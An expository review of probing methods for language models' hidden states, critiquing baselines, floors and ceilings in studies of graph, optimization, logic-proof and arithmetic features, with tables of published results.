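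$$\Delta \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \Delta \le \frac{M^2\, I(X; Z \mid O)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

$L(O)$ is the most that the target can change per unit of $Z$, $M$ is the largest total change that $Z$ can cause, and $I(X; Z \mid O)$ is the information, in nats, that $X$ adds about $Z$.

### When the data become less informative

Garg tested the method on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of the same effect. Each generated problem had 32 studies. The model received each study's estimate and the variance of its sampling error, $\sigma_i^2$. The true effects differed between studies with a variance $\tau^2$, which the model had to infer from the scatter of the estimates.

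The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of the studies' ideal weights, $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$. For two studies with sampling variances of 0.1 and 1, the sum is 11 if $\tau^2 = 0$ but only 2.3 if $\tau^2 = 0.5$. For sampling variances of 5 and 10, the same change in $\tau^2$ lowers the sum only from 0.30 to 0.28. The floor used only the sampling variances, and the ceiling used the estimates as well.

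After training, Garg switched to problems in which sampling error was a much larger part of the total variance. The median share rose from 31% to 71%. These are averages over five runs of the largest model:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 78% | 82% |

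Most of the fall in the raw score is due to a lower ceiling, because noisier estimates contain less information about $\tau^2$. The fall is therefore weak evidence that the model's representation got worse. Weak identification explains more of the lost headroom than weak target sensitivity does. Conditional probing would not have shown this, because the gain over the sampling variances also fell by about half, from 0.58 to 0.31.

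Although the share was stable, the model did worse on the new data. Its prediction error rose twelvefold, and the ratio of that error to the error of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$ rose from 1.03 to 2.1. Garg did not calculate the lowest error possible without knowing $\tau^2$, so it is unclear how much of this deterioration was avoidable.

### Place names and true statements

Garg also computed floors for several published probes of language models. Each floor measures how much a decoder can learn from the spelling or wording of the model's input, using only the probe's training data. In principle, this text gives the decoder access to the same information as the model. Any probe performance above the floor therefore reflects what the model adds through computation or through knowledge from its own training.

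The floor for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes of place coordinates used counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name. Garg set the ceiling to 1.

| Places | Floor | Probe R², Llama 2 7B | Probe R², Llama 2 70B | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% and 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% and 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% and 4% |

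Spelling accounts for a large part of the raw scores, but the world and US probes still score far above their floors, while the New York probes do not. Names in New York often include a borough or a number, and the larger model's score there lies within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, but these scores could also come from better use of clues in the names. A random split also puts names from the same region in both the training and test sets, so spelling patterns learned in training can help in testing. The world result therefore does not conflict with Barenholtz's failure to predict coordinates on held-out continents.

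Garg's results for truth were also mixed. Marks and Tegmark had reported in 2023 that a direction in the hidden states of Llama 2 models separates true statements from false ones. Garg found that predictions from wording alone were close to guessing on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but were right 97% to 99% of the time on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A statement that a very large number is "larger than" another is usually true, so a probe trained and tested on those statements shows little about the model.

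Transfer between datasets was better evidence. Classifiers trained on the wording of the number comparisons got 49% of statements about Spanish–English translations right, while the published probes got 97%. Classifiers trained on the wording of statements about cities and their negations got 50% of negated translations right, while the probes got 96% to 99%.

The scale was misleading for two other transfers. A wording classifier trained on "larger than" statements was wrong about every "smaller than" statement, because the same clues now indicated the opposite answer. This put the floor at 0, so a probe that was right 55% of the time would appear to recover 55% of the headroom, although it barely beat guessing. Garg therefore does not compute $U$ when a floor is well below chance.

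### What a graph's header gives away

Structural features allow a more exact analysis, because a program can compute them from the full text and the ceiling is therefore 1. Da Ros and colleagues probed for nine features of graphs like the earlier example with 100 nodes and 1,902 edges. Take those two header numbers as the simple properties:

| Feature | Value from the header alone |
|---|---|
| Nodes | 100 |
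| Edges | 1,902 |
| Nodes divided by edges | 0.053 |
| Edges divided by nodes | 19.02 |
| Density | 3,804 / 9,900 = 0.384 |
| Mean degree | 3,804 / 100 = 38.04 |
| Degree of node 1 | Not determined |
| Maximum degree | Not determined |
| Minimum degree | Not determined |

For the first six features, a flexible decoder given the two numbers already scores 1, so even a perfect probe score cannot show that the hidden states contain anything about the graph beyond its header.

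The floors for the other three depend on the collection of graphs. Suppose every graph has 100 nodes and randomly placed edges, with densities spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The mean degree then has a variance of about 523 across graphs, while the variance of node 1's degree around its graph's mean averages about 20. The header's floor for the degree of node 1 is therefore about 523/543, or 0.96. For the maximum degree it is about 0.99, because the largest of 100 degrees varies less than the degree of a single node among graphs of the same density. A probe with an R² of 0.95 would fall below both floors.

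If every graph instead had exactly 1,902 edges, the header would be the same each time and both floors would be 0. The same R² of 0.95 would then be strong evidence that the hidden states reflect the edge list. The collection of graphs therefore matters as much as the probe. Da Ros and colleagues warn that probes may exploit correlations among the instances.

The ceiling also depends on where in the input the researcher takes the hidden state. At the end of the header, no edge has appeared yet, so the ceiling for the maximum degree is no higher than the header's floor.

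### How the reference points can mislead

Choosing different simple properties for the baseline can reverse the conclusion. If they include the number of times each node appears in the edge list, the floor for the maximum degree becomes 1, even when every graph has 1,902 edges. This baseline is reasonable for testing whether the model represents which nodes share an edge, but it is too strong for testing whether the model counts each node's edges, because it already includes those counts.

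Garg recommends choosing the baseline based on the research question, before looking at the probe's scores. If there is no obvious choice, a study can report a series of increasingly detailed baselines. In Garg's re-analysis of probes for the board game Othello, the baseline score rose from 0.62 to 0.80 as the summary of past moves became more detailed.

The floor also depends on which decoder is used. For four graphs covering every combination of 50 or 100 nodes and a density of 0.2 or 0.4, a flexible decoder can compute density exactly from the numbers of nodes and edges, but the best linear regression on them has an R² of only 0.73. A linear probe on hidden states that reached 0.95 would beat this linear floor. That would suggest that the network had made density easier to read than it is from the raw counts, perhaps by carrying out the division, but it would not show that the hidden states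 contain any information beyond the header.

Underestimating either reference point can make a probe look better than it is. Suppose a probe scores 0.7 and the ceiling is 1. If the true floor is 0.6, the probe recovers 25% of the headroom, but if a weak decoder puts the floor at 0.4, it appears to recover 50%. When Garg used only linear decoders for the meta-analysis, the estimated ceiling on the original data was 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82. A linear probe with an R² of 0.60 then appeared to recover 95% of the headroom, but with the exact reference points it would recover 73%.

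For the published language-model probes, setting the ceiling to 1 lowers any positive share, while floors that miss some clues in the text raise it. Garg therefore treats those shares as approximate. They become unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. When predicting a user's education from a conversation, predictions from wording alone were right 97% of the time and the probe's were right 96% of the time. That one-point difference gave a $U$ of −0.24, so comparing the two raw scores is clearer in such cases.

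## Language models given optimization problems

The 100-node graph in the earlier examples comes from a study by Da Ros and colleagues, who compared what probes can decode from language models' hidden states with the models' own answers. The version accepted by the journal *Computers & Operations Research* covers five open models and 1,341 instances of four optimization problems. For features that take real computation, linear probes had smaller errors than the Llama models' answers. The two models that reason before answering often did better than their probes.

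### Four problems in three formats

Besides graph colouring, Da Ros and colleagues used three standard problems. In bin packing, the task is to fit items of given weights into as few bins as possible. In job-shop scheduling, each job has to visit several machines in a set order, and the goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. In the knapsack problem, the goal is to choose the most profitable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit.

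They grouped 31 features by how much work a language model would need to find them:

| Problem | Stated in the text | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | Capacity, number of items | Largest and smallest weight | Mean weight |
| Graph colouring | Nodes, edges | None | Density, nodes per edge, edges per node, degree of node 1, mean, maximum and minimum degree |
| Job-shop scheduling | Jobs, machines | Number of operations, longest and shortest duration | Mean duration |
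| Knapsack | Capacity | Largest and smallest weight and profit; weight, profit and efficiency of item 1 | Mean weight, profit and efficiency |

The number of operations is the number of jobs times the number of machines, and efficiency is profit divided by weight. The effort groups are only a rough guide to difficulty. Density and mean degree count as high effort although they can be calculated from the header, while finding the largest of 1,000 profits counts as low effort. In bin packing, finding the largest weight requires no search because every instance lists its weights in descending order.

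Each instance appeared in a standard format, in English and in a code-like notation. The standard format for a knapsack instance begins like this:

```
AlmostStrong001
AlmostStronglyCorrelated
2593
777 928
701 842
```

The third line gives the capacity, and each later line gives one item's weight and profit. The English and code-like versions label these numbers, but the standard version does not. The prompt did not explain the layout either, so a model had to recognize the format or guess what the numbers meant.

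### Asking the models directly

For direct querying, each prompt named the problem, described one feature and contained the whole instance. The model had to return a single number without any explanation, or null if it could not determine the value. This is hard for a Llama model, which has to average hundreds of weights without writing out intermediate steps.

An earlier conference paper, Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Probing LLMs on Optimization Problems*, had used only prompts, despite its title. It found that models sometimes failed to recall even the simplest features stated in the text. The first version of the later study added probes and tested Llama 3.2 3B on all 26,860 available instances. Depending on the problem, the model gave exactly the right answer this often:

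| Format | Stated in the text | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98–100% | 37–90% | 0–14% |
| Code-like | 96–100% | 19–46% | 0–12% |
| Standard | 6–54% | 10–23% | 0–1% |

The 90% is for bin packing, perhaps because the English text mentions that the weights are in descending order, which puts the largest first and the smallest last.

For the accepted version, Da Ros and colleagues cut the collection to about a twentieth of its size and added Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. In English and code-like texts, all five models read the stated features without error, except for some mistakes by the 3B model on knapsack capacity. The standard format remained difficult even for large models. On the two stated features of bin packing, gpt-oss-120b had a mean absolute error of 314 in the standard format and 0 in the others. Since the formats contained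 the same numbers, the unlabelled layout probably caused the errors.

Larger models did better on features that require computation. Each doubling of parameters raised the share of answers within 1% of the true value by 5 to 8 percentage points for low-effort features and by 3 to 6 points for high-effort ones, depending on the format. These trends are based on five models from two families. The gpt-oss models reason before they answer, whereas the Llama models in this comparison answered immediately. On high-effort graph features in English, gpt-oss-20b had an average error of 0.005, while the much larger Llama 3.3 70B had an average error of 13. Reasoning therefore probably explains much of the apparent effect of size.

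Da Ros and colleagues also asked the Llama models to write out their reasoning before the number, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. This prompting consistently made the 3B model less accurate, and its answers took 87% longer to generate. The 8B and 70B models took 27% and 53% longer, respectively, and did not show the same consistent drop in accuracy.

The reasoning models also returned null more often on high-effort features. This complicates any comparison of errors, because an error can be calculated only when the model gives a number. A model that answers only the easy instances can have a small average error, while a probe has to make a prediction for every instance. For mean item weight in bin packing, the study lists no error for gpt-oss-20b in any format, presumably because the model never answered.

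### Probes against direct answers

Da Ros and colleagues ran each model on the instance alone, without a question, to get hidden states for the probes. They pooled the final layer's hidden states by taking the mean, the maximum or the last token's state. Their linear probe was the ridge regression described earlier, fitted on at most 128 principal components. They also tried two nonlinear probes, a small MLP and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones.

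Their results section concludes that neither direct querying nor probing dominates, but their discussion describes the probes' errors as consistently lower. The appendix gives the average errors for mean-pooled states, which make it possible to check. It covers 165 combinations of problem, format, feature group and model. Counting how often the linear probe and the direct answers had the lower error gives:

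| Feature group | Linear probe lower | Direct querying lower | Tied | No direct error listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the text | 13 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| Low effort | 23 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| High effort | 39 | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The results section therefore describes the whole comparison correctly, but the discussion's description fits only part of it. For the three Llama models, the linear probe had the lower error in 33 of the 36 high-effort comparisons and tied in the other three. For the two gpt-oss models, direct answers had the lower error in ten high-effort comparisons and the probe in six. On low-effort features, the probe always had lower error than direct answers from the 3B and 8B models, but it outperformed the 70B model only in the standard format. All 13 of the probe's wins on stated features were also in the standard format.

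The errors for high-effort features in English show how the advantage changes from model to model. Each cell gives the error of direct querying, then that of the linear probe:

| Model | Bin packing | Graph colouring | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 115 / 1.5 | 220 / 1.8 | 240 / 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 / 2.1 | 43 / 1.9 | 251 / 5.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 / 3.4 | 13 / 1.8 | 43 / 6.0 |
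| gpt-oss-20b | none / 4.4 | 0.005 / 1.7 | 0.9 / 6.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.4 / 4.0 | 0.09 / 1.8 | 0 / 5.9 |

Almost all of the change comes from better answers. The probes did not improve with model size, and in bin packing the smallest model had the lowest linear-probe error for every format and feature group. One possible reason is that larger models have longer hidden states, so 128 components may preserve less of the information in them.

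This table omits job-shop scheduling because its high-effort results look suspicious. The linear probe and the boosted trees both had an error of 0.000 for mean duration, for every model and format. Llama 3.1 8B also had an error of 0.000 when it answered directly from the code-like text, although averaging a long list without intermediate steps should be difficult for it. This may be because the mean duration barely varied in the smaller sample, so a probe could succeed by always predicting the same value. Without job-shop scheduling, the high-effort count is 31 to 10 in the probe's favour.

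The probes' errors were also far from zero. For graph colouring, the linear probe's average error over the seven high-effort features was between 1.7 and 2.0. Density and the number of nodes per edge are usually small fractions that add little to this average, so the typical error for each of the other five features was between 2.3 and 2.8. When problems were written in English, every model could copy the numbers of nodes and edges exactly from the text, but the linear probe's estimates of these numbers were off by 17 to 26 on average.

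The nonlinear probes rarely beat the linear probe. Boosted trees had a lower error in only five of the 165 combinations, and the MLP never did. This is only weak evidence that the hidden states encode the features linearly, because the MLP seems to have trained badly. For knapsack capacity, its error was between 315,600 and 317,500 for all five models and all three formats, while the linear probe's error was between 21,900 and 46,100. In the first version of the study, which had many more instances and a linear regression without a penalty, the MLP often beat the linear probe. The ranking of the probes therefore depends heavily on how much data they have and how they are fitted.

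A more basic difficulty is that the probe is trained on labelled instances, from which it can learn the typical values, while the prompted model receives no examples. Suppose mean item weights in a dataset range from 95 to 105. A probe that always predicts 100 is never off by more than 5, even if the hidden states contain nothing useful. A prompted model that gives the capacity instead of the mean might answer 1,000. The probe's lower error would not show that the model had encoded the mean weight but failed to report it.

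The comparison also gives the prompted model an advantage, because its prompt specifies which feature to compute, whereas the hidden states come from a run whose prompt did not ask for any feature. A fairer test would give the prompted model labelled examples as well, and could include a baseline that always predicts the training mean.

### Training a model on the labels

*Generalization Boundaries of Fine-Tuned Small Language Models for Graph Structural Inference* (Podstawski, 2026) shows how much training on labeled examples can help a small model estimate graph properties. Podstawski trained three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to estimate twelve properties of graphs written as text. One was Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model in Da Ros and colleagues' study. The training method, LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. Podstawski scored the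 models' answers and did not probe their hidden states.

The main training set contained 1,200 graphs with 20 to 30 nodes, from three generators. Before training, Llama 3.2 3B's answers had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the true values and an R² of −1.87, so they were much worse than always predicting the mean. After training, the rank correlation was 0.985 and the R² was 0.969. These figures are for graphs written as adjacency lists, which give each node's neighbours together. The graphs and properties differ from those of Da Ros and colleagues, but the size of the improvement suggests that much of the probes' advantage over prompted models could come from training on labels.

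The trained models partly generalized to new kinds of graph. When Podstawski trained them on two generators and tested them on the third, rank correlations for adjacency lists ranged from 0.89 to 0.96, but R² fell to between 0.47 and 0.80. The models still ordered the graphs well but predicted their values less accurately. For edge lists, the layout of the standard graph-colouring format, R² was between 0.06 and 0.56. On graphs with 140 to 150 nodes, about five times the training size, rank correlations were 0.75 to 0.85 for adjacency lists and 0.60 to 0.66 for edge lists. Podstawski suggests that adjacency lists are easier because attention can find all of a node's neighbours in one place.

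To compare individual properties, Podstawski trained the models separately on ENZYMES, a collection of biological graphs. These are some of the rank correlations on test graphs written as adjacency lists:

| Property | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-4-mini | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum degree | 1.000 | 0.964 | 1.000 |
| Mean degree | 0.978 | 0.998 | 0.821 |
| Density | 0.978 | 0.871 | 0.989 |
| Average clustering | 0.792 | 0.803 | 0.835 |
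| Diameter | 0.767 | 0.817 | 0.786 |
| Global efficiency | 0.879 | 0.855 | 0.879 |
| Chromatic number | undefined | 0.187 | 0.006 |

Average clustering measures how often a node's neighbours are joined to each other, and the diameter is the largest distance between any two nodes. The chromatic number is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the graph, so finding it means solving the colouring problem.

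Podstawski describes a gradient from properties a model can read near a single node to properties of the whole graph. The pattern has exceptions. Qwen2.5 3B reached only 0.668 for minimum degree, lower than its score for diameter. Mean degree and density follow from the numbers of nodes and edges, which every prompt included. The models also estimated global efficiency well, even though it depends on the distances between all pairs of nodes. Podstawski attributes this to the correlation of global efficiency with density and degree. Shortcuts of this kind can also help a probe.

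Llama failed most clearly on the chromatic number, giving the same answer for every graph, which leaves the rank correlation undefined. Podstawski calls this a genuine boundary for such models and notes that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But Podstawski acknowledges that the narrow range of possible values or the distribution of training labels may also have contributed.

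The results on generated graphs are a reason to take those alternatives seriously. With adjacency lists, the three models' average R² on these graphs was between 0.966 and 0.972. If the average covers all twelve properties, as the paper states, the probe for chromatic number cannot have failed completely, because eleven perfect scores and one score of 0 would average only 0.917. (The paper's averages need some caution, since the twelve R² values it lists for Llama on ENZYMES average 0.673, not the reported 0.720.) The models may have estimated the chromatic number of generated graphs from correlated properties such as density, and this may have been harder on ENZYMES.

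### The missing controls

Da Ros and colleagues varied the model, format, pooling and type of probe, and scored the probes on held-out instances. Their results are therefore good evidence that many features are at least approximately decodable. They are weaker evidence about whether the models computed those features, because the study did not include untrained networks, control tasks or baselines based on simple properties of the input.

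Probing an untrained network would be especially useful because the linear probes did about as well on a 3B model as on a 120B one. If the probes depended on sophisticated computation, they might do better on larger models. They could instead be relying on simple information about the input tokens, which even random layers preserve.

Mean pooling can compute a feature that the model itself did not compute. Suppose that one coordinate of each weight's hidden state is proportional to the weight. For items weighing 700, 700 and 400, averaging the hidden states gives a value proportional to 600, the mean weight, even if the model only represented each weight separately. Mean weight, mean profit and mean duration are high-effort features for a model that has to answer directly, but they may be among the easiest for a probe on mean-pooled states.

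The first version's results are consistent with this. In the standard knapsack format, the linear probe's error on high-effort features was 6.6 with mean pooling, 24 with maximum pooling and 34 with the last token. Mean pooling also reduced the error on low-effort features, but by a smaller factor. Those errors were 87, 160 and 235, in the same order. A probe on the last token would better test whether the model had averaged the numbers, because the researcher does no averaging in that case.

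Probing only the final layer, on the other hand, could understate what the models encode, because earlier layers may encode some features more clearly.

Da Ros and colleagues also warn about correlations among the instances. They wanted to find out whether the hidden states can be reused as descriptions of an instance. For that purpose, it matters more whether the descriptions help with a practical decision than whether the model computed a feature. They say they are not proposing language models as a replacement for programs that compute features exactly.

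### Choosing an algorithm

They tested the choice of which algorithm to run on an instance. Different algorithms do well on different instances, so choosing one for each instance can beat using the same algorithm every time. For graph colouring, the choice was between two fast methods, DSATUR and MAXIS. DSATUR repeatedly colours the node whose neighbours already have the largest number of different colours, and MAXIS looks for large sets of unconnected nodes that can share a colour. Bin packing had two algorithms to choose from, the knapsack problem had three and job-shop scheduling had twelve.

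Da Ros and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the best algorithm from the hidden states. If several algorithms tied for best, predicting any of them counted as correct. They compared these classifiers with ones trained on the 31 handcrafted features and ones trained on features from instance space analysis, a method for studying which properties make an instance hard for a given algorithm. The simplest baseline always predicted the algorithm that won most often in the training data.

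With boosted trees, the hidden states and the instance-space features led to similar accuracy:

| Problem | Instance-space features | Hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 0.866 | 0.907 | +0.041 |
| Graph colouring | 0.903 | 0.918 | +0.014 |
| Job-shop scheduling | 0.982 | 0.991 | +0.009 |
| Knapsack | 0.611 | 0.586 | −0.025 |

Only the difference for bin packing was statistically significant. The handcrafted features performed about as well as the instance-space features. The choice of language model also mattered little, since the largest average difference from Llama 3.2 3B was 0.006.

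Always predicting the most frequent winner, regardless of the instance, was right about 80% of the time, which makes this parity less meaningful. Averaged over the four problems and all sets of inputs, logistic regression was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than this baseline, boosted trees were 4.1 points more accurate, and the MLP was 1.3 points less accurate.

Two classifiers that stay close to such a rule will have similar accuracy even if their inputs contain very different information. If a four-point difference made two methods comparable, the rule would be comparable to both. The similarity between the 3B and 120B models has the same weakness, because a better representation had little room to improve the results. These are averages, however, and could hide a larger improvement on one of the problems.

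The first version of the study is more favourable to the hidden states. It used only Llama 3.2 3B but had about twenty times as many instances, and a baseline that always named the most frequent winner was right about 70% of the time. Logistic regression improved on this by 0.149 and boosted trees by 0.192. Boosted trees reached an average accuracy of 0.891 with hidden states and 0.899 with instance-space features. This is better evidence that the two perform similarly, since both were far above the baseline. It also suggests that the gains in the accepted version are small partly because there were fewer instances to learn from.

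Even there, the hidden states may have matched the handcrafted features because they encode the same simple properties, such as a graph's size and number of edges. Parity therefore does not show that the model computed anything difficult about the instances. A classifier given both sets of inputs could test this, as in conditional probing. If adding the hidden states to the handcrafted features did not raise accuracy, they would offer nothing more for this decision than a short program can extract with much less computation.

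## Language models given logic, arithmetic and programming problems

Da Ros and colleagues probed for features that describe a problem before it is solved. Other studies probe for steps of the solution, such as how late a statement comes in a proof or what value a variable has partway through a calculation. These targets are closer to reasoning, but later steps also tend to come later in the text and to be worded differently, so a probe may succeed even if the model hasn't worked out any of the structure.

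### From a proof to a graph

Zhong and colleagues worked mainly with ProofWriter, a collection of small logic puzzles in English. Each puzzle has a theory made of facts and rules, a query to judge true or false, and a proof. Here is a short puzzle in the same style:

- Facts: Anna is kind. Anna is smart.
- Rules: Kind and smart people are cold. Cold people are green. Green and smart people are nice.
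- Query: Anna is nice.

The proof becomes a directed acyclic graph, a network of one-way arrows that never form a loop. Each statement about Anna is a node, and an arrow runs from each premise to the conclusion it supports. This proof has five nodes and five arrows: kind → cold, smart → cold, cold → green, green → nice, and smart → nice.

If $L(v)$ is the number of arrows on the longest path from node $v$ to the final answer, the depth of $v$ is

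$$\mathrm{depth}(v) = \max_u L(u) - L(v)$$

| Statement | Longest path to the answer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Anna is kind | 3 | 0 |
| Anna is smart | 3 | 0 |
| Anna is cold | 2 | 1 |
| Anna is green | 1 | 2 |
| Anna is nice | 0 | 3 |

The definition uses the longest path because a shorter one can be misleading. For example, an arrow leads directly from "smart" to "nice", but that step also requires "green", which must be derived first.

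The distance between two statements is the number of arrows on the longest path from one to the other, so "smart" and "nice" are 3 apart. No path connects "kind" and "smart", so they have no distance and the probe skips them. Two statements are adjacent if an arrow joins them in either direction. An arrow joins "smart" and "nice", so they are adjacent even though their distance is 3.

### Three probes for one graph

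To get a vector for each statement, Zhong and colleagues gave the model the theory followed by that one statement, and averaged the hidden states of the statement's tokens. The depth probe turns this vector $z_v$ into a score $\hat d(v) = w \cdot z_v$. For every pair in the same proof where $u$ is one level deeper than $v$, training minimizes

$$\log\!\big(1 + e^{-(\hat d(u) - \hat d(v))}\big)$$

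The loss is 0.69 when two statements have equal scores and 0.13 when the deeper statement's score is higher by 2. This loss trains the probe only to put statements in the right order, so the main measure is the rank correlation within each proof.

The distance probe predicts distance as $w \cdot |z_u - z_v|$, with a separately trained $w$, and minimizes the squared error. The adjacency probe computes a score of the same form, converts it to a probability, and minimizes the logistic regression loss with extra weight on adjacent pairs.

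The absolute difference makes these two probes nonlinear and the three results less independent than they look. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state equals a statement's depth. The absolute difference in that coordinate is then the gap in depth, which predicts both distance and adjacency well. According to an appendix to the paper, 90% of the 6,026 test-set pairs one level apart were adjacent, compared with 8% to 11% of pairs two to five levels apart. A rule that calls a pair adjacent whenever the gap is 1 would have an F1 of 0.86 on these pairs. A model that encoded only depth could therefore do well on all three probes.

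In Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers, all three scores rose quickly in the early layers, peaked together around layer 25 and then fell slightly. The probe placed shallow statements most accurately when applied to earlier layers, and deep ones when applied to later layers. Arrows that span several levels also became easier to detect in later layers. For that comparison, Zhong and colleagues rescaled each group's scores to run from 0 to 1, so it shows where in the network the probe detects long arrows best, but not how well it detects them.

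They then rebuilt whole graphs. The procedure takes the statement with the highest depth score as the final answer and points every arrow from the shallower statement to the deeper one. It gives every other statement its most probable outgoing arrow, then adds any arrows that pass thresholds for distance and adjacency. In one example, the graph from layer 0 was mostly wrong, while the graph from layer 22 recovered five of the six true arrows with few false ones. By layer 28 the longest arrow was missing again. However, the procedure starts with only the statements in the proof, so it doesn't test whether the model distinguishes them from the many facts in a theory that the proof doesn't use.

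The pattern across layers was similar for school word problems (GSM8K) and programming problems (TACO). Another language model extracted the GSM8K graphs from worked solutions, so those labels are not exact. A program derived the TACO graphs from reference solutions, but the TACO test set had only 60 problems.

### What the theory gives away

Zhong and colleagues compared their probes with three baselines. One gave the model the statement without its theory, one replaced the hidden states with a bag of words, and one shuffled the labels. All three did much worse than the probes on ProofWriter. The statement alone gave a weak signal, the bag of words gave a weaker one, and the shuffled labels gave rank correlations near zero. The first two baselines were somewhat stronger on GSM8K, probably because the wording of everyday problems reveals more about their structure.

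These baselines make it unlikely that a statement's wording explains its decoded depth. Position is not a good explanation either, because every statement in a proof comes after the same theory and so starts at the same token position.

But none of the baselines controls for a simpler clue. The theory contains the premises word for word and usually doesn't contain the conclusions, and attention can easily detect a repeated sentence. In the five-node proof, a probe that scored the two copied statements 0 and the other three 1 would have a rank correlation of 0.89 with true depth, without any reasoning from the model. The baseline that leaves out the theory removes this clue along with everything else in the theory. Scoring the depth probe only on derived conclusions would be a better test.

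The input, as the paper describes it, also leaves out the query, so the model cannot determine where the proof ends. This matters less for conclusions, whose depth is roughly the number of steps needed to derive them, than for facts first used late in the proof. If the last rule in the example also required that Anna be red, the fact "Anna is red" would have a depth of 2, although it needs no derivation. The depth probe therefore cannot achieve a perfect score.

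### Correct and incorrect answers

Zhong and colleagues next tested how well the graph could be reconstructed while the model was reasoning in words. They stopped Qwen3-14B after a set number of generated tokens, from 0 to 8,192, appended each statement of the proof and rebuilt the graph. Reconstruction scores started out similar for generations that ended in correct and incorrect answers, but then kept rising for the correct ones and stayed relatively flat for the others.

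This could mean that a successful model gradually organizes the proof internally, or that it has written the proof down. If the generated text already contains "Anna is cold, so she is green", the model can get the order of those statements from the text. A baseline that predicts the graph from the generated text would distinguish these explanations.

In a second version of the experiment, the probes took as input the hidden states from the points where the model itself mentioned a statement. These probes could use position as a shortcut for predicting depth, because a model usually mentions deeper conclusions later and the same probe was used at every position.

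Zhong and colleagues also used those probes in a steering test on Qwen3-4B. After the model had generated 384 tokens, they found the places where it had mentioned statements from the proof. They changed the layer 21 hidden states at those places, by at most 0.1% of their size, in the direction that brought the three probes' predictions closer to the true graph. The model then continued from the altered states. In some runs, they repeated the step after 1,024 and 2,048 tokens.

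They tested 121 problems that the model had originally got wrong and 121 that it had got right, running each three times. They compared these runs with unsteered runs that continued from the same first 384 tokens.

| Steering after | Correct, originally wrong (of 363) | Correct, originally right (of 363) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 47 | 332 |
| 384 tokens | 63 | 331 |
| 384 and 1,024 | 71 | 336 |
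| 384, 1,024 and 2,048 | 73 | 334 |

Steering produced 16 to 26 more correct answers on the problems the model had got wrong, though most of those answers stayed wrong. It changed the number of correct answers on the other problems by between −1 and +4. These are net changes, so they don't show how many individual answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the three unsteered runs had 15 to 17 correct answers each and the steered runs had 19 to 26.

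The experiment did not compare the steering with a random change of the same size. Every answer is either true or false, so a disturbance that only made the model's answers less stable would correct some wrong ones. It should also have made some right answers wrong, but the total number of right answers hardly changed, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. The steering also used the true proof to calculate each change, so it may have given the model information about which statements mattered. The result is some evidence that the model uses the information the probes detect, but it doesn't show that the model uses depth, distance or adjacency in particular.

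### The values of variables in arithmetic

With arithmetic problems, researchers can ask the more direct question of when a model finds each intermediate result. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", along with three examples of how to write out the steps before the answer. Every value is a single digit. Finding B takes one step and finding A takes two.

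For every combination of token position, layer and variable, they trained a separate linear classifier to choose among the ten digits. Each had 10,000 training problems and 2,000 test problems. All problems at one level of difficulty follow the same template, so neither position nor sentence order can give away a value. For Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level, "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?", these were the highest accuracies at any layer and position:

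| Variable | Steps needed | Before the written steps | During the written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Probe accuracies close to 18% recur across models, which suggests that those probes were just guessing a common value. Probes decoded a value that the problem stated outright with 100% accuracy before the written steps. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute the answer as they write, rather than while reading the problem.

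An earlier version of their paper concluded instead that models solve one-step problems while reading. In the final version, the probe for B in "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3" reached only 50.5% before the written steps. The training and test problems in the final version share no arithmetic expressions, such as "2 + 3".

This split matters because only 110 additions and subtractions of two single-digit numbers have a single-digit result, so 10,000 training problems would repeat each one about 90 times. A probe could then learn to match a state encoding "2 + 3" with the label 5, even if the model had not added the numbers. If the model had computed 5 and stored it in a consistent form, a probe trained on 1 + 4 should also predict 5 for 2 + 3. A control task could have revealed the same problem if it had given each expression a fixed random label.

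Even a perfect score on new expressions would leave some doubt about whether the model computed the answer, because a linear classifier can add. Suppose the hidden state contains the two digits $a$ and $b$ as numbers. A classifier that gives each candidate answer $c$ the score $2c(a+b) - c^2$ always ranks the true sum highest. For 2 + 3, the candidates 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. These problems mix addition and subtraction, which makes this harder because the state would also have to encode the second digit with the right sign.

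The 100% accuracies during the written steps are not very surprising, because accuracy rose only a few tokens before the value appeared in the text, and a model that is about to write a 5 must encode it linearly in its last layer. The accuracies before the written steps are more informative, and for one-step values they are well above guessing. Across nine models, accuracy for B in the two-step problem ranged from 28.9% to 67.4%. The models had therefore partly encoded some results while reading the problem, although none passed the 90% accuracy that Kudo and colleagues required.

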